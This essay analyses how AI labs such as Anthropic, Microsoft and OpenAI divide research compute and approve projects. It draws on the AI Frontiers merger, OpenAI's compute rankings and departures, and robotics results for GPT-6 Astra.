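Even the total compute of some labs is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on an Nvidia chip. Google and Meta also use their chips for cloud customers and other products, so outsiders can only guess how many their AI labs get.

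Anthropic has published a partial breakdown of its research compute. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed that labs report three things, including compute allocation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations took 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. One week may not be typical, and Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less compute than training very large models. The figure also doesn't show how many research paths Anthropic is pursuing. Treating safety as one path and everything else as another would give an effective number of 1.1, but that number is low only because the other 94% combines every approach to making models more capable.

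Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a possible way to verify it. A company would log the chip-hours of every workload, and the owner, code and datasets of each research job. About every two weeks, it would publish totals for broad categories, such as serving customers and research that improves capabilities, for an outside auditor to check. Because the scheme is designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, it puts all research that improves capabilities into one category, so the published totals would not show how much compute dissenting programmes receive. The internal log would be far more useful, because an auditor with access to it could use each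 job's owner and code to sort the jobs by research path. Small paths would still be difficult to measure. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could limit the error in their totals to about 6%, and three of the five paths in the invented lab have 6% of the compute or less.

Executives occasionally describe the division themselves. Mark Chen did so for foundational research at OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has done so for scaling and innovation. These statements are hard to use without knowing what the speaker includes in each category. A new data filter, for example, could count as foundational research or as routine work on the main bet, depending on the definition.

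### Headcount, job adverts, papers and author lists

Without compute figures, the most natural measure for outsiders is headcount, but it is a poor guide to where the money goes. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. If the invented lab had twenty people on each path throughout, a count of staff would give an effective number of five both before and after the reorganisation, and would not show the shift of compute to path A. Headcount can also exaggerate concentration, because engineers who maintain the shared training code may be counted in the main team even though every other team relies on their work.

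Company-wide headcounts don't help much either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's notes on the filing, gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, including staff who aren't researchers. Headcount is also becoming a weaker measure of how much research gets done. Infobae reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, so a team of four with a large allowance for agents might now do more than a team of twelve without one.

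Job adverts mainly show which skills a lab thinks it lacks. Several adverts for researchers in continual learning might mean that leaders have decided to expand the subject, or that the people who worked on it have just resigned. A lab can move thirty of its own staff to the main bet without advertising, so adverts don't record the most direct kind of concentration. Their wording is also unreliable, because a company can describe almost any post as work on new methods.

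Papers are more informative about content, but labs have the strongest reasons to keep their main bet secret. The lab in the example might publish nothing on path A and three papers on each of the four alternatives. A reader who counted the papers would conclude that the lab spread its effort evenly over those four, when together they had only a fifth of the compute. Studies that count papers across the whole field have the same bias. Papers also appear months or years after the work, so a team that lost its compute in the spring can still be publishing in the winter. When papers on a path stop, the project may look cancelled from outside, but the cause may be a new secrecy rule, because leaders who begin to take an unpopular idea seriously have good reason to stop their researchers publishing on it.

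Author lists are better for tracking what individual researchers work on. If five researchers used to publish on alternative architectures and all five then appear among the contributors to a flagship model, they have probably changed direction. But the report on a large model can credit hundreds of people, and it may list someone who spent a week on evaluation beside someone who spent two years on training. A listed researcher may still spend most of the week on the old project. Contributors who left before publication may be missing, depending on the company's policy. An outsider can reduce some of these errors by asking researchers what they work on now and how much compute they have, though the people most willing to answer have usually left the company.

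## Changing who decides: Microsoft's AI Frontiers

The September move changed who made decisions about the group's work, and that can be enough to end a research path. Langford, one of the people who left, published *The End of AI Frontiers* on 6 November 2026. In it, he doesn't accuse Microsoft of cancelling any particular project.

### How a path can end without a cancellation

Suppose a team of six is studying a new training objective. Its sponsor, the executive who defends its budget, approved the project because she thought it might prove useful in five years. After a merger, the team reports to a different executive, who did not choose the project and loses nothing if it fails. Even if he has nothing against the project, he asks this team, like every other, how much its work will improve the next flagship model, due in six months. The old sponsor would have considered a published result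 on a small model a success, but that result counts for little under the new criterion.

The team now also has to apply for compute through its new division's queue. The managers who run the queue give priority to requests that help the next main run, so the team asks for 15 units and gets 5. That is enough for a few small runs, but not for the comparisons that would convince a sceptic. Two of the six team members expect another year of this and take jobs elsewhere, including the only person who fully understood the training code. The remaining four make little progress, so their manager sensibly moves them to data work. The project ends without anyone deciding to cancel it, so it wouldn't appear on a list of cancelled projects.

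Each of these decisions is easy to defend, and an executive who made all of them could truthfully deny having shut anything down. A new sponsor can also save a line of research, as the same merger might have done if the previous executive had been giving the project too little compute.

### From Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI

Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024), the group's web page before the move, dates the group's founding to October 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, Langford, who had been at Microsoft Research since 2012, and several colleagues concluded that the lab was too loosely organised to keep up with groups that had more support and focus. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* calls him the leader of AI Frontiers, but Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024) names Ece Kamar as the group's managing director, so Langford's account is a co-founder's, and he may not have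 seen every decision.

He describes the group's management as messy, somewhere between top-down and bottom-up, with disagreements that were sometimes hard to resolve. Compute was already often a severe bottleneck under Microsoft Research, so the move did not create the shortage. The move might even have eased it, since Microsoft AI was much larger and had its own chips.

Most of the group's roughly fifty people worked on agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. They built AutoGen, a framework for coordinating several agents, and Fara, a model that operates a computer. Langford and several others in New York worked on the training method. In 2024, Microsoft Research's *Mission of AI Frontiers* still gave new "architectures and learning signals" a central place. By July 2026, all three research areas on the group's web page concerned agents, and the page listed Dion, the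 predecessor of one of the New York projects, under past work. The listing is weak evidence that the work had stopped, because past work also included Fara, which the group had published a new version of in June. But well before September, probably only a minority of the group was interested in the research that Langford cared about most.

Microsoft AI had changed even more. Microsoft created the division in March 2024 to develop its Copilot assistant and other consumer products (Bowden, *DeepMind co-founder joins Microsoft to lead Copilot development*). Its head was Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then the start-up Inflection. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what he could do (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*), until a revised agreement in late October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial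 general intelligence independently. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman announced a Superintelligence team that he would lead. The division's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other researchers would turn their attention to it (Axios, 2025, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*). The division also had a new cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips for its research (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

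In 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, handed Copilot to other executives so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* quotes Suleyman's plan to put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver world-class models over the next five years. So by the time AI Frontiers joined in early September, the division's main task was to build large models that could compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

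Langford concedes that the merger could make sense on the surface, since it combined two AI organisations that were each ahead in some areas and allowed them to concentrate their efforts better. In practice, he says, the former Inflection leaders' philosophy of "scaling, and aggressively not research" was incompatible with his group's, and its emphasis on data was far from his group's work. He still calls it an understandable mistake, because scaling is straightforward and people who have to balance size against innovation often keep one and drop the other. He also grants that bigger models make better predictions and bring more predictable returns.

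His post is less specific about how the new managers treated the group. He claims there was plenty of evidence that they did not really want it, but he gives none. He also does not say which innovations he tried to get adopted, whom he approached or what answer he got. He wrote the post at most nine weeks after the move, which is little time to get a new method into a large training run but enough to find out whether anyone is interested. Mint quotes an anonymous commenter who had also moved into Microsoft AI from another team and was "feeling the same thing". One unnamed commenter adds little, but Langford also reports that every other member of the founding leadership team seems to have reached a similar conclusion to his.

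He found places for his staff as best he could and then left. He says he did not return to Microsoft Research partly because it lacked a route into products and partly because trust had broken down. Its researchers had worked on the understanding that good work leads to good things. In his view, AI Frontiers had done good work and Microsoft had moved the group without its consent.

### What the New York researchers had built

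The papers on the three New York projects (Dion3, Next Latent and the Full Bandwidth Transformer) show how much Microsoft stood to gain or lose.

In *Dion3*, Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to speed up Muon, an optimiser that Chinese developers used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5. Muon rebalances the update to each matrix of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate it. It needs fewer training steps than the older AdamW, but each step takes longer because the computation needed for rebalancing grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Dion3 rebalances only the rows with the largest accumulated updates, typically a quarter or an eighth of them at a time. Updates to the other rows keep accumulating until those rows are selected. Combined with faster matrix routines and less communication between chips, this makes the optimiser's part of each training step up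 to six times as fast.

The team expected at best to match the quality of Muon, but models with 1 to 14 billion parameters ended with a slightly lower loss than under NorMuon, a Muon variant. At 14 billion parameters the loss was 2.162, compared with 2.189 under NorMuon, although that model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. The optimiser takes up 1% to 17% of total training time, so making it six times as fast would save only about 1% to 14% of the total.

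The Next Latent objective trains a Transformer to predict its next hidden state as well as the next token. The hidden state is the list of numbers, produced by the last layer, that the model uses to choose a token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small side network that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. Training penalises its errors along with the usual errors in predicting text. A standard Transformer can look up any earlier word, so standard training does little to make it summarise what it has read. The extra penalty pushes it to put everything it needs for later predictions into the hidden state.

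The effect was large on puzzles that require planning. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with ordinary training to between 54.8% and 58.7%. In a test of tracking a sequence of rearrangements, the side network was trained on sequences of 12 steps and was still more than 95% accurate at 36, where ordinary Transformers failed. The gain was small on ordinary language, where a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 59.21% on eight tests, against 58.82% for a standard one. By the paper's own account, this improvement was inconsistent across tasks. The larger benefit was speed, because the side network can draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check together. This made text generation 3.3 times as fast on books and 2.4 times as fast on code.

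Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, change what a model passes from one token to the next. An ordinary Transformer uses the last layer's hidden state to pick one of about 100,000 tokens, and only that token goes back to the first layer. The hidden state has 1,536 numbers in the version they trained, but a choice among 100,000 tokens carries only about 17 bits, so most of what the last layer computed never gets back to the first. The Full Bandwidth Transformer feeds the whole hidden state back along with the token, which adds less than 1% to the computation for each generated token.

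Such a model is harder to train because each token's input depends on the previous token's final state. The computer would have to process a text one token at a time, losing the parallel processing that makes Transformers efficient to train. The team instead runs the whole text through the network in parallel, then runs it again with each token receiving the preceding token's final state from the previous pass. Extra passes take more compute, so in the main schedule 75% of training batches get one pass, 22% get two and 3% get three. This averages 1.28 passes, or 28% more training compute for the same number of tokens. Without the three-pass batches, the loss became unstable when the team repeated the feedback more times than in training.

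The team tested the method on models with 1 billion parameters and up to 400 billion tokens. It estimates that these models match or approach standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. But training with the extra passes takes 1.28 to 1.5 times the compute, so by this estimate the saving in training compute is at most about 15% and may be nothing. Some individual results were much better. After further training to follow instructions, the 400-billion-token model with 1.28 passes solved 71.8% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. A standard model solved 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion, which took about twice as much compute. On a programming test, the new model scored 47.6%, compared with 44.9% for the standard model with equal data and 50.0% for the one with a trillion tokens. The new model had to process each prompt twice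 to reach 71.8% and 47.6%.

Langford bases his question about the value of halving training and inference costs on experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He says they suggest that a variant of the design might match a model twice its size. His own group's paper supports a smaller saving in training. Its stronger claim is that a model of the same size performs better at almost the same cost per generated token, which could matter more to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

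### Whether this work contradicts scaling

Dion3 is compatible with scaling, and a lab that uses Muon could adopt it to scale more cheaply. The Next Latent objective leaves the architecture unchanged, and at its simplest setting it trained as fast as the standard method. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* quotes Nadella as wanting models with "real product impact", which he measures partly by test scores and partly by lower running costs. The objective would also help lower those costs, since a model that generates text two or three times as fast should cost less to run.

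A manager who judged Next Latent by its loss would reject it. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than the standard one at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 10.88 against 10.52. Taking logarithms gives a loss of 2.387 against 2.353, which is higher by 0.034. That difference is larger than the improvement Dion3 achieved at 14 billion parameters. Whether Next Latent succeeded therefore depends on the criterion, which a new manager can change without knowing anything about the project.

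The Full Bandwidth Transformer is closer to a dissenting programme. Wang and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor longer training can give the lower layers access to what the upper layers have already computed. But they also present the design as something new to scale, a way to use more computation on each token when good data runs short. It can start from an ordinary model three quarters of the way through training, so a lab could try it without abandoning its main run.

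Langford's complaint is thus about relying on scaling alone, and he was not asking Microsoft to give it up. Still, Microsoft AI's leaders had reasonable grounds for caution about the new design. Nobody had tested it above 1 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to find out which of several similar designs works best at large scale. In its current form, it is incompatible with multi-token prediction, a common way to speed up models. It also complicates some kinds of reinforcement learning, and the paper's proposed solutions are hypothetical. It makes a model's written reasoning less useful for safety monitoring too, because more of the computation happens outside the text.

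These objections are a reason to test the work cautiously, but they don't justify refusing to consider it, least of all Dion3, which is free software and has results at 14 billion parameters. Langford doesn't say which projects he put forward, so we can't tell whether anyone refused Dion3.

The New York work would have been fragile under any manager. Interns led the Next Latent and Full Bandwidth projects, and Langford expects no internships with the group in the coming year. Kwangjun Ahn, an author of the Next Latent and Dion3 papers, had moved to Nvidia by mid-August, before the merger, so departures had begun before the change of managers. Further departures after September may have ended the New York work.

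### Microsoft's account

Microsoft describes the move as a continuation. In the 14 September version of the group's Microsoft Research web page, *AI Frontiers*, it wrote that the group would pursue the "same goal of frontier and cutting edge agentic and model research" at Microsoft AI. It called the division a natural fit because of its focus on humanist superintelligence, Suleyman's term for highly capable AI that remains in the service of people. Microsoft published this almost eight weeks before Langford's post, and Mint found no public response from the company to his criticisms.

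Microsoft AI's hiring also counts against the claim that it rejects research. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the Superintelligence team recruited Ali Farhadi, the institute's former chief executive, Hanna Hajishirzi, who researches language models, and Ranjay Krishna, who works on models that combine text and images. All three kept their university posts. Nadella's memo also lists "the next set of research breakthroughs" among the goals of the superintelligence effort.

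Hiring such people suggests that Microsoft wants some research. However, Hajishirzi led the development of OLMo, an open language model, and that experience would also be very useful to a lab that only wanted to build better models by the current method. GeekWire describes the Superintelligence team as focused almost entirely on building its own frontier-level models, and Mint mentions seven new Microsoft models presented at the company's Build conference in 2026. This suggests that the division mainly wants research that improves its next models. That would suit the agent builders who made up most of AI Frontiers, and "same goal" may describe their position fairly. Langford's account may be equally fair for the few people who worked on new objectives and architectures.

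### One approver or several

The disagreement about AI Frontiers is partly about whether a company should give more than one executive the power to approve a research project. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They assume that people make mistakes when evaluating projects, and that an organisation's structure determines which mistakes get through. If any of several sponsors can fund a project, a good idea that one of them rejects gets another chance, but so does a bad one. If every approver in a chain must agree, the organisation stops more bad projects but also loses more good ones.

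Suppose two approvers decide independently, and each accepts a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If either can fund a project alone, they fund 1 − 0.4² = 84% of good projects and 1 − 0.7² = 51% of bad ones. If both must approve, they fund 0.6² = 36% of good projects and 0.3² = 9% of bad ones. The table applies these rates to 100 proposals, 20 of them good, and counts each funded bad project as a loss of 1 and each funded good one as a gain of either 1 or 10.

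| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net result, gain of 1 | Net result, gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sponsors | 16.8 | 40.8 | −24.0 | 127.2 |
| One approver | 12.0 | 24.0 | −12.0 | 96.0 |
| Two signatures | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 64.8 |

When good projects gain only as much as bad ones lose, strict approval is best for this set of proposals. When they gain ten times as much, independent sponsors are best even though most of what they fund is bad. To find the break-even point, let q be the share of proposals that are good, G the gain from a good project and B the loss from a bad one. Compared with two signatures, independent sponsors fund an extra 48% of good projects and an extra 42% of bad ones, so they do better when

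0.48·q·G > 0.42·(1 − q)·B

This requires q to be above about 47% if G equals B, but only above about 8% if G is ten times B. With these approval chances, the break-even point is the same whichever of the other two arrangements a single approver replaces.

Before September, Microsoft Research could approve a small experiment by the New York researchers without Microsoft AI's agreement, and in principle Microsoft AI could also have backed such work itself. Afterwards, only Microsoft AI could approve it. In the model, going from two possible sponsors to one lowers the share of good projects that get funding from 84% to 60%. But the merger could also have helped ideas get from Microsoft Research into products. That had required one organisation to fund an idea and the other to adopt it, which has a 36% chance in the model. Putting both decisions under one management would raise that to 60%. This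 corresponds to the argument for the merger that Langford concedes.

This simple version of the model leaves out several things that matter in a lab, including a fixed budget. Suppose the lab divides 600 units of compute equally among the projects it funds and, as in the invented lab of the previous section, a convincing test takes 15. One approver would fund 36 projects with nearly 17 units each. Two independent sponsors would fund almost 58 with about 10 each, too little for a convincing test of any of them. The model also assumes that the sponsors judge independently. If both look at the same loss curves and always agree, adding the second sponsor doesn't change which projects get funded.

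It also leaves out time. A three-year project may need its sponsor's approval three times. If each decision were independent, a good project would have a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of surviving all three years with one approver, and about 59% with two. Real decisions are less random, since an executive who approved a project last year will probably do so again. A change of manager removes that advantage, and the project has to win approval from scratch. Researchers can also see what a new manager wants and stop proposing anything else, so the approval rate may look good while the range of proposals shrinks.

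For AI Frontiers, the model's most important omission is that approvers can have different standards. If Langford is right about his new managers at Microsoft AI, they were much less likely than Microsoft Research to approve a good idea for a new architecture. Suppose they had a 20% chance of approving one. With Microsoft Research still able to fund the work, 68% of such ideas would have got a start, compared with 20% with Microsoft AI as the only sponsor. Merging the two organisations under someone who shared Microsoft Research's standards would have left the figure at 60%, so in this example most of the loss comes from the remaining sponsor's standards.

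## Control of compute: OpenAI

OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for compute, so a researcher can keep the same team, manager and project and still lose the compute needed to test an idea. Microsoft, by contrast, changed who approved the New York group's work by moving the group.

### How OpenAI ranks its projects

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described how OpenAI allocates compute in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (1 December 2025). Every month or two, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. OpenAI has about 500 research staff. It allocates compute according to the ranking, partly so that everyone can see what the priorities are. Chen said that people are very creative about making backroom deals for chips, and that the hardest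 decision is to tell a team that OpenAI can't support its project right now.

Granting a project too little compute to be viable ends it more slowly and less openly than a refusal would, because the team has no convincing result to show at the next review and drops in the ranking.

Frequent reviews make slow research more likely to be cut. If a project needs six months to produce a convincing result and has a 90% chance of surviving each review, its chance of lasting that long is 73% with a review every two months (0.9³) and 53% with one every month (0.9⁶). Leaders who believe in a project can still protect it for years. Chen gives the example of reasoning models, which OpenAI backed when pretraining and post-training were working well and few people saw a reason to invest in anything else.

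OpenAI also sets aside a large part of its compute in advance for the methods it considers most scalable and most responsible for general intelligence. Pachocki described this rule in an interview from about March 2026, which the blogger Ernest transcribed in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. He conceded that this isn't always the most efficient allocation, because the same chips could speed up many smaller projects. But each smaller request looks reasonable by itself, and a lab that granted them all might never do the work it considers most important. Luan described the same problem at Google.

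Other research then absorbs any shortage. If a lab reserved 60 of its 100 units of compute for its main project and a surge in demand for its chatbot took 10, the remaining projects would fall from 40 units to 30, losing a quarter of their compute, while the main project kept all 60.

When Pachocki decides which methods to prioritise, he considers the evidence and the rigour of the experiments. He also asks whether researchers understand the method, expect it to scale, and can build on it, or whether it is a one-off. These are sensible questions, but a new method does not yet have a scaling curve to show whether it will scale.

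### The Financial Times report and Chen's reply

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to a February 2026 article carried by The Irish Times. The teams working on Sora, a video generator, and DALL-E, an image generator, felt neglected because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said the company was somewhat willing in theory to do other research, but resources were so hard to get that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said that OpenAI now treated language models as an engineering problem and was making very large gains that way.

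In December 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude had become much better at writing code. In the interview published at the start of that month, Chen had warned against getting caught up in such races, because an update that puts a lab ahead for a few weeks matters far less than finding the next paradigm. Chen was talking about research and Altman about a product, so their positions don't strictly conflict. The code red also can't explain the whole shortage, because OpenAI had begun to wind down some projects well before December, and Chen said that he and Pachocki had already spent six months strengthening pretraining.

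Most of the testimony is anonymous. The newspaper names three people who left over the change in strategy, but only one of them, Jerry Tworek, is known to have fought over compute. Andrea Vallone worked on the safety of ChatGPT's users, and the economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was giving up impartial research for work that promoted the company. Still, the ten employees' accounts are roughly what one would expect from the rule Pachocki explained a month later.

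Chen replied that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute. His earlier interview suggests that he was counting exploration, which he said there uses more compute than training "the actual artifact", meaning the finished model. Almost any large developer could say the same, because final training runs take a minority of research compute. Exploration in this sense includes even work on better data for the next language model.

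Both accounts can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab has 3,000 units of research compute and 300 projects. The final training run takes 300 units. Twenty highly ranked projects, all about language models, take 120 units each, or 2,400 in total. The other 280 projects share the last 300 units and get about one each. If a convincing test takes 15 units, as in the earlier examples, none of the 280 can complete one. The lab's research chief can truthfully report that 90% of compute goes to exploration and that researchers are running hundreds of projects, even though no idea outside language models can get a fair test.

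The lab could improve matters without taking anything from the top twenty. If it turned down 260 of the small projects, the remaining 20 would have 15 units each, which is just enough. So a high refusal rate is not in itself a sign of neglect, and Chen may be right that saying no is good leadership. Neglect depends on whether any project outside the main bet still gets enough compute.

The newspaper and Chen seem to disagree about the trend. The employees described a shift away from experimental work, while Chen said that such research "continues" to take the majority. These accounts could both be true, since a share that fell from 80% to 55%, for example, would still be a majority. Comparing the sizes of grants by subject before and after December 2025 would settle most of this, but OpenAI has not published them.

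Pachocki has an argument for concentration that goes beyond the four premises set out earlier. He said that a research director normally tries not to worry too much about how good the current model is, but that models are about to do much of the research themselves. The quality of the next model will then affect how fast every project moves, including those unrelated to language models. If he is right, a team studying a rival method might gain more from a better coding agent than from a slightly larger allowance of chips. However, an agent mainly saves labour. It can write the training code for a new architecture in an afternoon, but the team still needs chips to run it, and a lab with many productive agents will have more experiments waiting for the same chips.

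### Tworek, Pachocki and continual learning

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had around thirty employees, and worked on the reasoning project that became o1. He also helped build GPT-4 and the company's first coding models, and was running the reasoning models team when he left in January 2026. He told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders had rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the argument ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

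He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release without losing what it learned before. This is difficult in large part because training on new material changes the parameters that hold the old knowledge. A model can therefore get better at one task and lose its ability at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer could retrain the model on old and new data together, but not after every conversation.

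In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Tworek argues that models have no good mechanism for updating their beliefs and internal knowledge after a failure. He would hesitate to call a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. He thinks AGI could arrive by 2029 but expects it to require continual learning. He also complains that the large companies are all developing nearly identical technology, which pushes researchers towards short-term wins.

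Pachocki agrees that continual learning is essential. When his interviewer asked about the people who had left OpenAI to pursue it, he said he was a little confused by the movement, because he thinks OpenAI is already working towards it. His evidence is in-context learning, the subject of the GPT-3 paper. A model that reads a few examples in its prompt can often perform a new task without any change to its parameters. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use what it has read more efficiently. Pachocki considers in-context learning much more data-efficient than training a model on a task by reinforcement learning. He expects scale and some new ideas to bring further gains.

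The main question is whether what a model needs to learn can be put into text that it reads. If a coding agent spends a day finding out why a company's software keeps crashing, it can save notes for the next agent to read. This works well for facts, such as which server to restart first. It may work less well for a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire, because notes can describe a skill without providing the practice. The model also has to process the notes again each time, and they take up limited space. Changing the parameters would avoid both problems but bring back the risk of forgetting. It would also mean that the model kept changing after its developer had tested it.

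Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving both systems the same month of tasks and the same compute, then measuring how much each had improved and how much it had forgotten. But the system with notes would run on a flagship model that OpenAI had spent years improving, while the other would need a new method for updating a model of similar strength. With little compute to develop that method, Tworek's side would probably lose, and the result would reveal little about the idea. A scientific disagreement can turn into a dispute about resources in this way even when everyone acts in good faith.

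According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture more promising. The details are not public, so Pachocki may have had excellent technical reasons. The procedure was weak, though, because Tworek's scientific opponent was also one of the two people who ranked the projects, and there is no sign that Tworek could have turned to an independent sponsor. His record suggests that he deserved one, since he had helped build the reasoning models that Chen now presents as proof that OpenAI backs unpopular ideas. However, reasoning was easier to back, because it started from language models that OpenAI had already trained and researchers could measure progress quickly by checking answers to mathematical problems.

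### The end of the side quests

In 2026, OpenAI went from withholding compute to closing products and dissolving teams. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists the closure of the Sora app and cuts to the Atlas browser and hardware devices. It counts at least eleven executives and project leaders who left between April and July. It attributes the cuts largely to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications and had taken the grocery-delivery company Instacart public. Some employees told The Information that her arrival had shifted power from research teams to product teams.

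This is a different explanation from a belief in scaling. An executive preparing a company for the stock market might close an expensive video app whether or not she thinks scaling is the best route to better models. Money was certainly a concern. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that Altman urged staff to abandon "side quests" while the company moved compute between projects and prepared for a possible listing in early 2027.

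Sora also shows that closing a product doesn't immediately end the research behind it. The Sora team joined a research programme on world simulation under Aditya Ramesh, and OpenAI's new robotics team grew out of that programme, as The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports. To generate a realistic video, a model has to capture something of how objects move and collide, and a robot needs the same knowledge.

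Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left the company. In his farewell message, which 智东西 gives in Chinese, he wrote that it is easy in life to fall into the trap of focusing only on what matters most, but that a research lab needs diverse exploration to develop in the long term. His own project had just been cut, so he was hardly neutral. Pachocki's practice of reserving compute rests on the opposite worry, that a lab which pursues everything interesting will neglect what matters most. The two views conflict mainly over how much compute to leave for varied research once a lab has reserved a share for its main bet.

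The breakup of the OpenAI for Science team is weaker evidence that research is narrowing. In April, the company merged this team of about ten people into the group behind Codex, its coding agent. Prism, the team's application for scientists, stopped being a separate product, and the team's head, Kevin Weil, left. But the team applied OpenAI's general models to science, so it didn't challenge the company's main bet. The scientific work also continued without the team. Pachocki had said in March that a model's ability to make discoveries was now the milestone he cared about most, and OpenAI's later models produced results on open mathematical problems.

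### Robotics: starved or overtaken

Robotics is harder to judge because OpenAI has disbanded a robotics team twice, first in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed the first closure on a shortage of robot data and saw a more efficient path to AGI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024) dates the start of a new group to around late March 2024. OpenAI's partnership with Figure, a humanoid robot maker, ended in February 2025 when Figure decided to develop its own AI. OpenAI then began its own humanoid project, and Altman hopes to show the robot publicly in 2027.

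In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved the separate team. Its researchers moved into the main research organisation under Chen, while the applied and hardware groups moved into the product organisation under the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI told Fortune that the change would speed up its work on robots. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI's researchers had believed at the start of the year that the best route was through models such as Sora, but that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had since proved directly applicable to robots.

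OpenAI had therefore dropped a hypothesis as well as a team. A research path is overtaken when another method does the same job better in a test its own supporters would accept, and starved when its resources run out before anyone can make that comparison.

Several tests support the view that general models have overtaken specialised ones. Infobae reports that, in an Nvidia study, an agent based on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot model on the same benchmark. A study by other researchers, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), tested Astra on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. The study also tested vision-language-action models, which learn from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction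 directly into movements, and the best of these reached 28.0%. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra ranked above all 40 public robot models on another benchmark, RoboDojo, although it succeeded in only 22.48% of 2,100 trials.

Astra is also slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team had it control a simulated robot for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, so the team had to pause the simulation for a total of more than two and a half hours, whereas a real robot can't stop halfway through a step. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interprets OpenAI's decision as a sign that it no longer regards robotics as a special problem. But he still sees a place for small models that run on the robot's own computer, because large language models are slow and need a constant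 connection to a remote server.

Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, tried to find out which part of the job needs a large model by separating understanding a task from controlling the movement. They began with Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Its plan had the right objects, destination and order of work in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct, and it completed 8.3% of the tasks.

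The team then trained the model on 40 simple tasks in simulation, such as picking up and stacking objects. The model learned first from its own successful attempts and then through reinforcement learning, with partial rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. After training, 85% of its movement commands were correct and it completed 74.0% of the simulated tasks, compared with 72.2% for Astra. On real robot arms, both models succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. The small model took an average of 146 seconds per task and cost $0.29, while Astra took 397 seconds and cost $4.87.

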